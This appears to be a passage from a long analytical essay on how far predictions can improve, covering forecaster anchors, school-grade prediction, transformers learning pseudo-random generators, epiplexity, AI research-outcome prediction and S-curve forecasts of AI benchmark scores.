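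This is useful evidence about football, but the games were not very lopsided. A team with nine wins playing a team with seven would qualify, and the simple model would give the stronger team only a 64 per cent chance of winning at home. Alexander is not convinced by the check either, because he thinks the results for geopolitical questions show that sports really are harder to predict.

The film results are better evidence against the objection, since studios do not try to make their receipts unpredictable. Goel and colleagues also cite research in which statistically corrected polls forecast the winners of American elections better than a well-known betting market. This supports their claim that simple methods can rival markets outside sport, but it also counts against the idea that markets are at the limit, because a corrected poll can beat a market only if the market has some learning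 error. Goel (2010), in a blog summary also titled *Prediction Without Markets*, accepts that markets may have a larger advantage in other applications.

On Metaculus, where most questions concern geopolitics, professional forecasters beat a constant forecast of 50 per cent by 0.13 Brier points. Alexander compares this with 0.04 for the markets in the sports data, and concludes that the professionals have already removed three times as much uncertainty as the sports results would suggest is possible. The 0.04 figure fits football, where the market's Brier score was 0.46², or about 0.21, against 0.25 for the constant forecast. For baseball the difference is only about 0.01.

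That is a good reason not to apply the sports figures to geopolitics, but it doesn't show that geopolitical forecasters have room to improve. A lead of 0.13 means the professionals score about 0.12. Suppose every event on the site has a true probability of either 14 or 86 per cent. Then even a perfect forecaster would score 0.14 × 0.86, or about 0.12. If the outcomes were instead fully predictable from public information, the same score would be entirely learning error.

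Some of the 0.13 may also require little skill. On the questions Bosse and colleagues generated, 29 per cent of the events happened, so always forecasting 29 per cent would beat always forecasting 50 per cent by 0.04.

Alexander reports one result that favours Reeves. He had an AI coding tool repeat the sports study with recent bets on the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi, and the tool reported almost the same figures as in 2010. If this is correct, forecasts in this field have not improved even though the markets are far larger. But he couldn't follow the tool's reasoning and does not vouch for the result.

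### Three estimates of the remaining room

Alexander then estimates how good a forecaster could become. On Metaculus's skill scale, he puts a constant 50 per cent forecast at about −20, an average person at 0, the best AI forecasters at 30, professional superforecasters at 35 and a perfect score at 100. He places Samotsvety, a team of exceptionally successful forecasters, between 40 and 50.

Each of his estimates, which he calls anchors, assumes that AI will eventually beat the best humans by the same margin as some earlier improvement in forecasting. One uses the improvement from simple statistical models to prediction markets in the 2010 study, which he converts into a maximum score of 56. Another uses Samotsvety's lead over other professionals. If Samotsvety scores 50 and the other professionals score 35, an AI with the same lead over Samotsvety would score 65.

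The last anchor comes from chess. Computers can now give the best human players a handicap of about 2.4 pawns, which he rounds up to 3. He estimates three pawns are worth about three times the difference between the world champion and an average grandmaster. He then applies the same multiple to the difference between Samotsvety and the professionals and gets a score of about 85.

To show what these scores would mean, he imagines an event that will happen but that a market prices at 50 per cent. He says the AI would, on average, give it a probability of 54, 56 and 62 per cent respectively.

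The changes on individual questions are much larger than these averages. Suppose that the market and the AI are both well calibrated, and that the AI's forecasts on questions priced at 50 per cent have a variance of v. Its expected Brier score on these questions is 0.25 − v, and its average forecast for the events that happen is 0.5 + 2v. An average of 54 per cent therefore requires a variance of 0.02. An AI would have this variance if it forecast 64 per cent on half of the questions and 36 per cent on the other half. The last column of the table gives such a pair of forecasts for each anchor.

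| Anchor | Skill score | Average forecast for events that happen | Brier score (market: 0.25) | Example forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model to market | 56 | 54% | 0.23 | 64% or 36% |
| Professionals to Samotsvety | 65 | 56% | 0.22 | 67% or 33% |
| Human to computer chess | 85 | 62% | 0.19 | 74% or 26% |

Even the improvement implied by the most cautious anchor would be useful, because a user who sees a price of 50 per cent would learn a lot from an AI that could reliably replace it with 64 or 36.

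Alexander admits that his conversions between scales are rough and that he relied increasingly on AI for them. If the root mean squared error on questions priced at 50 fell by 3 to 6 per cent, the average forecast for events that happen would rise to between 53 and 56 per cent, which is consistent with his anchor of 54, based on the 2010 study.

The other two anchors depend heavily on Samotsvety's score. The 50 comes from the team's own record page, which he calls something of an advertisement, and one of his reviewers suggested 40 for messier conditions. With 40, the team's lead over the professionals shrinks from 15 points to 5, and an AI that beat the team by the same margin would reach only 45 instead of 65. The chess anchor adds three times that lead to Samotsvety's score, which gives 95 if the team scores 50 and 55 if it scores 40. Changing this one uncertain score can therefore move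 the estimate across almost the whole range from a slight improvement to near-perfect foresight.

The scale is also logarithmic, so 20 points represent more progress at the bottom than further up. Alexander concedes that this could in theory remove the signal he is looking for, though he says most of the distortion is below zero. If there is some distortion higher up, a 15-point lead over Samotsvety would represent a smaller gain in accuracy than Samotsvety's own 15-point lead over the professionals.

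More fundamentally, all three anchors depend on the assumption that there is room for another advance. They can suggest how large it might be, but someone who thinks humans are already at the limit has no reason to accept any of them. The next advance might also not be the last. Chess is a particularly poor guide because it involves no chance, so perfect play always has a definite result. The gap between humans and computers shows how much learning error experts can have in a difficult game, but not how much of the error in election forecasts is learning error.

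### What many failed attempts can show

Another way to look for a limit is to have many people attempt the same prediction. The study of school grades from the first section grew out of such an attempt, the Fragile Families Challenge. Hundreds of researchers tried to predict six outcomes for children born in large American cities around 2000. For the grades, they had the 12,942 survey answers per child and 2,121 children whose grades they could use to train their models. The organisers then scored the predictions on other children with

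R² = 1 − (squared error of the model) / (squared error of always predicting the training average)

The best model explained 19 per cent of the variance in grades (R² = 0.19). The predictions of the other five outcomes were also poor.

When many teams try different theories and methods and none succeeds, an easy improvement is less likely to exist. But every team worked from the same survey of a small number of children. Lundberg and colleagues calculate that even if an expert could narrow the survey answers down to 1,000, a linear model that included those answers and all their pairwise interactions would have 500,500 parameters. Any team would struggle to estimate that many from 2,121 children. An R² of 0.19 is therefore compatible with a limit of 0.20, but also with a much higher limit that nobody could approach with so little data.

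The same caution applies to ForecastBench, where hundreds of entries have failed to clearly beat the market price. Many use similar language models and had access to the same prices, so they are far from independent attempts.

To find out why the predictions had failed, Lundberg and colleagues held 114 interviews with members of 40 families in the study. They chose many children whose grades were much higher or lower than the best model had predicted, and some whose grades it had predicted well. The person leading each interview did not know the child's actual or predicted grades, which reduced the temptation to steer the conversation towards an explanation.

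Some errors came from events after the last survey used for prediction. One was the death of Bella's father, described earlier. In a much more ordinary case, a boy called Charles attended an online school and usually worked in the dining room, where his parents could supervise him. During the term in which the study recorded his grades, he worked in the basement and often played video games. The model had predicted a grade average of 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 4, and he reported 1.75. His mother then ended the arrangement, and his grades recovered.

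In other cases the survey had missed something that already existed. Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities when Lola was young, but an elderly neighbour got the girl ready for school each morning, and her grandparents gave her an address that let her attend a better school. The survey did not record this help. Lola's average was 3.75, against a prediction of 3.04. The survey's question about closeness to one's mother was too coarse to capture the situation of a girl called Hennessey. She chose the lowest answer, "not very close", but she and her mother fought physically, and her mother sometimes threw her out of the house. The model predicted an average of 2.71 for her, and she reported 1.25.

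The interviews make a high irreducible error believable, because they identify specific facts that no method could have recovered from the survey. They don't show how much of the 81 per cent is irreducible, because almost any family can describe events that might explain a child's grades, and 40 families are too few to measure how much each kind of event matters. The researchers also looked for a short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions, and found none. The missing facts differed from child to child, so much better predictions would require many more questions and data on many more children.

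### Results that would separate the two views

If the best forecasts were already at the limit set by the events themselves, nothing could improve on them without new information. Researchers can test this by combining forecasts. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. The system was less accurate than the market consensus, but combining its forecasts with the consensus was more accurate than using the consensus alone.

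Averaging the AI's forecasts with the market's can beat the market alone only if the market has some learning error. Suppose the market's learning error, the mean squared difference between its forecasts and the true probabilities, is 0.010 and the AI's is 0.020, and that their errors are unrelated and average zero. The average of the two forecasts then has a learning error of (0.010 + 0.020)/4, or 0.0075, which is lower than the market's. If the market had no learning error, adding the AI's forecast could only make it worse. The result is therefore some of the best evidence that market prices fall short of the limit, though it does not show by how much.

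When good forecasters with the same information disagree, the size of the disagreement also sets a minimum on their average learning error. If one gives an event a 50 per cent chance and another gives it 70, that error is at least (0.7 − 0.5)²/4, or 0.01, whatever the true probability is. Agreement is less informative. When Astral Codex Ten asked two AI systems whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040, they answered 7 and 8.8 per cent, and a human superforecaster said 5 to 10. All three could be close to the true probability, or they could share a mistake because they relied on similar sources.

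For the school grades, researchers could train the same methods on data from 500, 1,000 and 2,000 children. If the error is still falling at 2,000, some of it is learning error. An error that had levelled off would be harder to interpret, because the methods might need data from a hundred thousand children to learn anything more. Lundberg and colleagues recommend comparisons like this, which change one part of the task at a time.

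Astral Codex Ten expected in July 2026 that the trend in AI scores would give a good idea within a year of whether the best human forecasters are at the limit for predicting world events, and would settle the question within two. If AI scores kept rising well past those of the best humans on questions that both had answered with the same information, that would refute the claim that humans are at the limit. A plateau would be weaker evidence for the claim. AI forecasters learn largely from what people have written and read much of the same news, so they could level off near human performance because they make the same mistakes.

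Some weaknesses of current AI forecasters are clearly flaws in the systems themselves. A forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen notes in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that AI agents sometimes misapply probability and can't read some web pages that people can. He takes the easily fixed flaws as a sign that the agents are not near their ceiling. This is a good reason to expect progress, but people can already read those pages, so fixing that flaw might only bring the agents level with the best human forecasters.

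If AI scores level off, developers can give the systems information they lacked. The British company Mantic already supplies its AI with specialised paywalled data, according to Hindustan Times. If such data raised the scores again, they would have levelled off because the systems lacked information, not because the events could not be predicted any better.

How close the best forecasters are to the limit may also depend on how far ahead they are forecasting. In a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described by Hindustan Times, superforecasters were as good at telling which events would happen 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters were at 60 days. The ordinary forecasters' accuracy at 300 days was therefore not the limit. Evaluators could compare AI systems with superforecasters in the same way. In a reply to readers, Astral Codex Ten draws a parallel with the weather, which nobody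 can predict six months ahead but which meteorologists predict six days ahead much better than they did in 1990. AI systems might likewise be unable to beat humans at predicting elections years away but clearly beat them at predicting events next month.

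## Tasks that only appear random

For elections, nobody can check how much of a forecaster's error comes from chance. A computer program that follows a fixed rule can produce numbers that look just as unpredictable, and for these the answer is none of it. One such rule, x → 5x + 3 modulo 16, multiplies a number by 5, adds 3 and keeps the remainder after division by 16. Starting from 7, it gives

7, 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4

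and then 7 again. A solver that sees no pattern in this list has a one-in-sixteen chance of guessing the next number. Anyone who knows the rule can work out every number from the one before, so the irreducible error is zero and every mistake is learning error.

The list is also less irregular than it looks. Odd and even numbers alternate, because 5x + 3 is even when x is odd and odd when x is even. The remainders after division by 4 repeat in the order 3, 2, 1, 0, and the remainders after division by 8 repeat every eight numbers. Each number therefore differs by 8 from the one eight places earlier, as 15 does from 7 and 14 from 6. A solver can use this pattern to predict the second half of the list without working out the rule.

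Programmers call rules of this kind linear congruential generators. The general form is

x_{t+1} = (a x_t + c) mod m

where a is the multiplier, c the increment and m the modulus. A sequence can run for at most m numbers before it repeats. It reaches that maximum if c and m have no common factor, a − 1 is divisible by every prime factor of m, and a − 1 is also divisible by 4 whenever m is. The example meets all these conditions, since 3 and 16 have no common factor and a − 1 is 4.

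### Neural networks that predict the generators

Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, trained transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, on sequences from such generators, then tested the models on sequences with new multipliers and increments. When the modulus was the same in training and testing, the models succeeded with moduli up to 2^32 (about 4.3 billion). When the test modulus was also new, they succeeded up to 2^16 (65,536), by a looser standard of 60 per cent accuracy.

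A single-layer model was enough for a fixed modulus of 2,048, and it used much the same shortcut as in the example. To predict a number, it mainly used the number that came a power of two places earlier (2, 4, 8 and so on), at the longest such distance the sequence allowed. Numbers that far apart have the same last binary digits, so the model could copy them. When Tao and colleagues blocked everything except this strongest link, the model still copied the last digits correctly but could no longer predict the others.

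Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, moved on to a harder family called permuted congruential generators. NumPy, a widely used library for numerical computing, has one of these as its default. They follow the rule

s_i = (a s_{i−1} + c) mod m,  x_i = f(s_i)

The solver sees only the outputs x, which the function f produces by scrambling the binary digits of the hidden state s and discarding half of them. Models still learned to predict the outputs for moduli m up to 2^22, or about 4.2 million. They needed to see about ½√m outputs before reaching 90 per cent accuracy, so quadrupling the modulus doubles the number needed. For the simpler generators, that number grew only as the fourth root of m.

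| Modulus | Outputs needed (½√m) | Accuracy reached | Training time on two A100 processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^16 | 128 | nearly 100% by output 128 | 4 hours |
| 2^18 | 256 | 99% at output 512 | 4 hours |
| 2^20 | 512 | 97% at output 640 | 10 hours |
| 2^22 | 1,024 | 93% at output 1,279 | 12 hours |

In a separate experiment, Tao and Barkeshli showed their models only the first binary digit of each number from a simple generator with a modulus of 2^16, so each output was a 0 or a 1. After 255 outputs, the model predicted the next one correctly 95 per cent of the time, while guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

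The training times in the table leave out the earlier training that some models built on. The model for 2^20 started from the finished model for 2^18, and the model for 2^22 started from the one for 2^20, so the total for the largest modulus was about 26 hours. Each run also included a small share of easier sequences with smaller moduli, starting at 1 or 2 per cent and falling to zero. When Tao and Barkeshli trained a new model directly on 2^20, its accuracy was only 4 per cent after 75,000 training steps. The data, network size and number of steps were enough only if the model learned an easier version of the task first.

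Tao and Barkeshli calculate that after the first output, about five more contain enough information to identify the multiplier, the increment and the hidden state. Any mistakes a model makes after that are learning error, and for the largest modulus the model needs roughly a thousand outputs to remove most of this error. Trying every combination instead takes about 3.75 × m^2.5 operations, where m is the modulus. That is about 10^17 for a modulus of 2^22, which is feasible on a large computer, but about 10^97 for NumPy's modulus of 2^128.

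The transformers are also far from being able to predict NumPy's generator. If the square-root rule continued to hold, a model would need about 9 billion billion outputs to do so. But Tao and Barkeshli cite an earlier attack by cryptographers that recovers the generator's hidden state from 64 outputs, using at most 20,000 hours of processor time. That attack assumes that the multiplier, modulus and scrambling function are known, and the transformers are given none of these. However, each transformer trains on a million or more sequences with the same modulus, so it can learn the modulus in advance, and only the multiplier and increment are new in the test.

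### Epiplexity

Irreducible error doesn't depend on how much computation a prediction needs, so the outputs of NumPy's random number generator count as perfectly predictable even though someone who can't do the calculation can't predict them. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides data into structure and randomness relative to an observer with limited computation.

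Their definition uses programs that assign a probability to every possible version of a dataset X. Each program must run within a time limit T. A program that gives the actual data a high probability makes them cheap to record, because data with probability P(X) take log₂ 1/P(X) bits. A longer program may predict better but takes more bits itself. The best program, P*, is the one that minimizes the total:

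|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the length of the program in bits and E is the average over possible datasets. The two parts of this minimum are

S_T(X) = |P*|  and  H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]

Epiplexity, S_T, measures how much structure an observer can usefully extract. Time-bounded entropy, H_T, measures how much still looks random to that observer.

A thousand tosses of a fair coin have almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can assign equal probability to every sequence. Their time-bounded entropy is 1,000 bits. A sequence that strictly alternates between 0 and 1, with a random first digit, also has almost no epiplexity, but its entropy is only 1 bit. Data have high epiplexity only when a long program predicts them better than a short one by enough to offset its extra length. The researchers estimated that text had more epiplexity than images, although images contained more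 information in total. More than 99 per cent of the information in one set of small images was unpredictable for their models.

The time limit explains how the same data can be noise to one observer and predictable to another. Suppose a cryptographically secure generator turns a secret key of 128 random bits into a million bits. An observer with unlimited computation can try every key, so the only real uncertainty is the 128 bits of the key. No efficient program can do this. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for n bits of output and an observer limited to efficient programs,

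n − 2 − nε < H ≤ n + c  and  S ≤ c + nε

where c is a constant and ε is the tiny advantage that an efficient test could have in telling the output from true randomness. Almost all of the million bits therefore count as randomness and almost none as structure. The proof assumes that secure generators exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved.

Finzi and colleagues compared how models learn three cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each containing 0 or 1, with a fixed rule that sets each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. The three rules are equally short and involve no chance. Models saw a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. They quickly learned rule 15, which only moves the pattern sideways, but made no progress on rule 30. On rule 54, they kept improving as training continued, and the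 estimated epiplexity was much higher than for the other two rules. In another experiment, which used only eight steps of rule 30, a model learned to predict the result as well as possible.

More computation can also make data look simpler. For rule 54, the researchers compared a model that predicted the final row directly with one that worked through the intermediate rows. With small computing budgets, the direct model did better, and epiplexity rose as it learned more of the patterns that move and collide in the grid. Above a certain budget, the step-by-step model suddenly did better and epiplexity dropped, probably because that model had found the short rule behind the patterns.

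Real and apparent randomness can also occur in the same task. Finzi and colleagues hid some of the starting cells of a cellular automaton, rule 30, and asked a model to predict the row four steps later. With h cells hidden, the model's remaining uncertainty fell to h bits, the most that the hidden cells could account for. The uncertainty above h bits had been learning error. But the computation needed to remove that error grew exponentially with h, so with enough hidden cells, no model trained with a practical amount of computation would have removed it.

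Epiplexity defines apparent randomness precisely, but it does not give evaluators a way to detect it. Researchers estimate epiplexity from training runs, most simply by measuring how far and for how long a model's loss stays above its final value. A run that never improves gives an estimate near zero, whether the data are random or the pattern is too hard for that model to find. On the generator with a modulus of 2^20, the failed run would have given a far lower estimate of structure than the successful one.

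### Predicting the results of AI research

Generators are designed to look random, but research results can be just as hard to predict without anyone intending it. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, using pairs of ideas from published AI papers, such as two ways of making a language model ignore its safety training. The solver reads a description of both ideas and predicts which one did better on most of the benchmarks in the paper.

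Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool that searches older papers. They compared this system with 25 researchers on 45 pairs, with five researchers judging each pair. Random guessing would get 22.5 of the 45 right on average.

| Predictor | Correct out of 45 | Score | Chance that a guesser does at least as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 29 | 64.4% | 3.6% |
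| Best expert on each topic | 27 | 60.0% | 11.6% |
| Majority vote of five experts | 22 | 48.9% | 61.7% |

The majority vote scored as close to chance as is possible on 45 pairs. Individual experts' answers matched the majority 75.1 per cent of the time, but five people tossing coins would match their own majority 68.8 per cent of the time, so the experts' agreement is little evidence of shared insight. The best experts' score of 60 per cent is inflated because Wen and colleagues chose them by their results on the same pairs.

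The system's score of 64.4 per cent only just meets the usual standard of statistical significance for beating chance. Its lead of 15.6 percentage points over the majority vote is also weaker evidence than it looks. If we treat the two scores as results from separate tests, the lead is about 1.5 standard errors, and luck would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight. A pair-by-pair comparison could strengthen or weaken that result.

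The system clearly did better than guessing on the larger test set. It got 77 per cent of 1,585 pairs right, which is more than 21 standard errors above 50 per cent. Pairs from the same paper are not independent, but even if the set were equivalent to only 100 independent pairs, the score would be more than five standard errors above chance. The smaller set was deliberately difficult, which may explain the system's lower score on it.

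Training made most of the difference. Without it, GPT-4.1 scored about 51 per cent on the same task, and the other leading models of the time did little better. Wen and colleagues describe this as no better than random guessing, but they asked every question twice, with the ideas in a different order each time, and counted the pair as wrong if the two answers disagreed. Independent random guesses would score 25 per cent under this rule, so 51 per cent may reflect some ability even without this training. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, improved only from 45.0 to 53.7 per cent after the same training.

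The system may have learned to recognise superficial signs of success as well as good ideas. To test this, Wen and colleagues had a language model suggest hundreds of features that the system might favour, such as greater complexity. Across the 289 features they kept, the system was right 81.3 per cent of the time when the winning idea had more of the feature and 68.5 per cent when it did not. The system therefore seems to use such features to some extent but does not depend on them. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas made little difference.

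A test on unpublished research is less convincing. The system got 21 of 33 pairs right, or 63.6 per cent, and random guessing would do at least as well 8 per cent of the time. Each pair compared a new idea with an existing method. If the existing method had won 20 of them, always choosing it would have scored almost as well as the system.

Even a perfect judge of ideas might not score 100 per cent, because some experiments give different results when repeated, as the re-runs in TasteVal showed. The highest achievable score is at least 77 per cent and may be higher.

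### Knowing which experiments are predictable

In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked a similar question about physics, chemistry and biology. Their benchmark has 405 tasks based on experiments published after March 2025. Each task is to predict an experiment's result from a description of the set-up and the measurements. Fifteen language models without web access scored between 14 and 26 per cent, and experts in the relevant fields scored about 20 per cent. The models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which their developers have since replaced.

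Guessing should score 10 to 13 per cent overall, because about 40 per cent of the tasks are multiple-choice questions with three or four options and the rest ask for a number or a written answer, which a guesser would almost never get right. The weakest model barely beat that, and the best scored about twice as much. The best model's 6-point lead over the experts is about two standard errors if the experts answered all 405 questions, and picking the top scorer of fifteen models inflates that lead somewhat.

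The difference between people and models was much clearer when they judged their own predictions. Both rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how predictable each result was without doing the experiment. Experts were correct about 5 per cent of the time on tasks they rated lowest and about 80 per cent on those they rated highest. The models were correct about 20 per cent of the time whatever rating they gave.

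Since the experts averaged about 20 per cent overall, they can have scored 80 per cent on at most a fifth of the tasks. Knowing which fifth is still valuable, because it can tell a laboratory which experiments it might skip. Two forecasters could each get 20 per cent of their answers right, with one giving every answer a 20 per cent chance of being correct and the other correctly giving a fifth of its answers an 80 per cent chance and the rest 5 per cent. Only the second forecaster would help the laboratory choose, and its Brier score would be 0.07 against 0.16 for the first, where lower is better.

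The models, too, were more accurate on tasks that the experts considered predictable, even though the models' own ratings did not identify these tasks. This suggests that some results are easier to predict from the description, for both people and models. Question format may explain part of the pattern, because models generally did better on multiple-choice questions than on numerical ones, and experts may have rated multiple-choice tasks as more predictable.

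Sehwag and colleagues also found evidence that the models could do better with what they already knew. Background facts chosen by experts raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average. When the researchers removed the facts that each model could already state when asked, more than 70 per cent of the total, accuracy fell for nearly every model. A reminder of a known fact adds no information, so the accuracy it adds must come from reducing learning error. When the models wrote their own background notes, their accuracy usually fell.

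### Why failure to improve is weak evidence

If a better method, more training or more computation improves results on new items, and neither luck nor leakage can explain the gain, then some of the earlier errors were learning error. This happened with Wen and colleagues' pairs and with the imitated coin flips, where a table of frequencies predicted better than two theories that used the same seven flips.

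Longer context and better measurement can also lower the irreducible error. Tao and Barkeshli varied how many binary digits of each number their models could see. With only one digit, accuracy was low at the 64th number, but it rose quickly as they revealed more digits. Given a longer sequence, the model could do well even with one digit. An item that looks random after 64 coarse measurements may therefore be predictable after 64 precise ones or 256 coarse ones.

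If performance does not improve, the change may have been too small or of the wrong kind. In Tao and colleagues' experiments with new moduli, the models soon learned to copy sequences that repeated within the visible context. Their accuracy on longer sequences stayed low for much of training and then rose suddenly, together with their accuracy on new moduli, so someone who had stopped training earlier would have seen no sign of this improvement. Models with at least three layers succeeded, but those with two failed. Models trained only on short, repeating sequences never learned to predict new ones, so more of the same data would not have helped.

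Secure generators are the extreme case because no practical amount of data, training or computation should make their output more predictable, yet someone with the key can predict every bit. To show that an item is unpredictable, an evaluator therefore needs evidence about how the outcome arises, as well as failed attempts to predict it. Even repeated experiments with different results are not conclusive, because a training run usually takes its random choices from a pseudo-random generator. A forecaster who knew the seed and the exact program could, in principle, calculate the result by running the program.

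## Forecasting future scores on noisy benchmarks

A forecaster who predicts future scores on a benchmark has to decide how high they can go, usually before anyone has checked which items are unpredictable. Scores tend to rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as systems run out of items they can still learn to solve. An S-shaped curve describes this pattern:

S(t) = L + (U − L) × σ(k(t − t₀))

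Here S(t) is the score at time t, L is the chance level, U is the ceiling and σ is the logistic function. The score is halfway between L and U at time t₀, and k sets how fast it rises. On this curve, the ratio of the distance covered to the distance left, (S − L)/(U − S), grows by the same factor every year.

Suppose that the chance level is close to zero and the best score rises from 60 to 80 per cent in a year. With a ceiling of 100 per cent, the ratio of the score to the gap below the ceiling rises from 60/40, or 1.5, to 80/20, or 4. Another year of growth by the same factor brings the ratio to 10.7, which corresponds to a score of about 91 per cent. With a ceiling of 90 per cent, the ratio goes from 2 to 8 and then to 32, and the forecast score is about 87 per cent.

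| Assumed ceiling | Ratio at 60% | Ratio at 80% | Forecast for next year | Forecast for the year after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 2.4 | 16 | 84% | 85% |
| 90% | 2 | 8 | 87% | 89% |
| 95% | 1.7 | 5.3 | 90% | 93% |
| 100% | 1.5 | 4 | 91% | 97% |

A straight line through the same two scores would reach 100 per cent next year and 120 per cent the year after.

The chance level matters most when scores are low. If a score rises from 30 to 40 per cent in a year on a test with four options per question, a forecaster who sets L at 25 per cent predicts 60 per cent for the next year, while one who sets it at zero predicts 51 per cent.

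### Why early scores barely identify the ceiling

All four curves in the table pass exactly through 60 and 80 per cent, so those two scores can't be used to tell which ceiling is right. A longer series helps little if the scores are low. The next table continues two curves that both start with scores of 10 and 20 per cent.

| Year | Ceiling 100% | Ceiling 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
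| 2 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 3 | 36.0% | 35.6% |
| 4 | 55.9% | 53.9% |
| 5 | 74.0% | 69.6% |
| 6 | 86.5% | 79.8% |

In the third year the curves differ by 0.4 points, but the standard error of a score of 36 per cent on 500 items is about 2.1 points, five times that difference. When scores are far below the ceiling and the chance level is zero, the formula is close to U × e^(k(t − t₀)), so a lower ceiling with an earlier midpoint produces almost the same early scores as a higher ceiling with a later one. The curves separate clearly only when scores are already high, and by then much of the period the forecaster wanted to predict is over.

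Forecasters therefore need other evidence about the ceiling, such as audits of the answer key, and should spread their probability over several possible ceilings. Suppose actual scores vary around the curve with a standard deviation of 3 points. In the first example, a forecaster who is sure the ceiling is 100 per cent puts the chance that next year's score will exceed 90 at 68 per cent. One who considers all four ceilings equally likely puts it at about a third.

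The best score on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025 was 80.9 per cent, well below the forecasts in Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* (2025). In February 2025, ten forecasters had given a median forecast of 94.2 per cent, with only a quarter of the probability below 90.5. Epoch AI later estimated that 5 to 10 per cent of the tasks were faulty. If so, even a perfect programmer might have scored only 90 to 95 per cent.

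### The 2025 AI Digest survey

AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI, asked the same question in a larger survey. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that the survey collected predictions for the end of 2025 from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Most respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. As a group, they were unusually confident about fast progress, since half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared the respondents' median forecasts with the results.

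| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |

SWE-bench Verified was the only one of the five benchmarks on which the median forecast was too high. Epoch AI's reviewer doubted that faulty tasks had held the scores down, because the estimated error rate was only 5 to 10 per cent and 87 per cent of the tasks had been solved by at least one of the many models Epoch AI had run. The reviewer suggested that models still fell short on some tasks, or that the forecast missed by chance.

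The 87 per cent figure is good evidence against a ceiling near 80, but it does not show that one system could reach 87 in a single attempt. If a model has a 10 per cent chance of passing a faulty task, it has a 65 per cent chance of passing at least once in ten independent runs, but the task adds only 0.1 to its expected number of passes in a single run. The median forecaster in effect predicted that one system would slightly outdo the combined record of all the models Epoch AI had tested. OpenAI later audited the tasks and judged at least 16 per cent of them seriously flawed, which makes it more plausible that faulty tasks explain part of the miss. But models passed some of those tasks too, so the audit does not establish where the ceiling was. The random selection of 500 tasks would typically move a score by less than 2 points, so if the 7-point miss was due to chance, most of it came from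 how fast the models improved.

Some forecasters also started from the wrong score. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its model o3 with a reported score of 71.7 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, and several respondents argued that scores would climb quickly from there. Binksmith and colleagues did not count that result because they understood it to be the best of five attempts, while the survey question allowed only one. The best score they did count was 62 per cent, in December 2024.

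RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended problems such as making a program run faster, has a different kind of ceiling. A score of 1 means matching a human expert's reference solution, but better solutions exist. The survey's estimated maximums for the seven problems were 1.36, 2.53, 1.25, 1.81, 2.51, 1.80 and 1.48, which average 1.82. Some respondents forecast a higher score than that, and Epoch AI suspects they had not considered the limit. A forecast slightly above 1.82 was still defensible, because the survey's background material also mentioned a very uncertain maximum of about 2.0 for someone with unlimited time.

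The score of 1.13 covers only five of the seven problems. Depending on which two are missing, the average maximum for the other five could be from 1.54 to 2.03, so 1.13 could be close to the maximum or far below it.

Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80 per cent chance of containing the result. For SWE-bench Verified, 87 per cent of these ranges contained the result, so most people who gave one had allowed for a score as low as 80.9. For Cybench, 70 per cent did. These figures are weak evidence about calibration, because all the ranges for a benchmark are tested against a single outcome, and fewer than half of the respondents gave a valid range.

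### Combining benchmarks on one scale

A forecaster can also use results from other benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with the method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which gives each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

This is the two-parameter curve of item response theory, applied to whole benchmarks instead of single items. The researchers fitted these values to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models with no benchmark in common can be compared if other models' scores link their benchmarks. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty would not change the predictions, so the researchers set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an easy benchmark, to zero. They also set its slope to 1.

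In data up to late 2025, the best models gained about 0.55 capability units a year. Suppose the best model scores 50 per cent on a benchmark with a slope of 2. A year of growth at this rate adds 2 × 0.55 = 1.1 to the input of σ, so the forecast score is 75 per cent. If the benchmark's true ceiling is 90 per cent, the same growth gives a forecast of only 71 per cent.

The formula has no such ceiling, which causes the largest errors for the leading models. On a benchmark with a slope of 2 and a true ceiling of 90 per cent, a score of 88 per cent corresponds to a capability about 0.9 units higher than the formula gives, or more than a year and a half of progress at the recent rate. At a score of 45 per cent, the difference is only 0.1 units. In practice, a model's results on other benchmarks reduce the error, and fitting a flatter slope for that benchmark can partly offset it. But if many benchmarks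 have unrecognised ceilings, progress will appear to slow as scores approach them.

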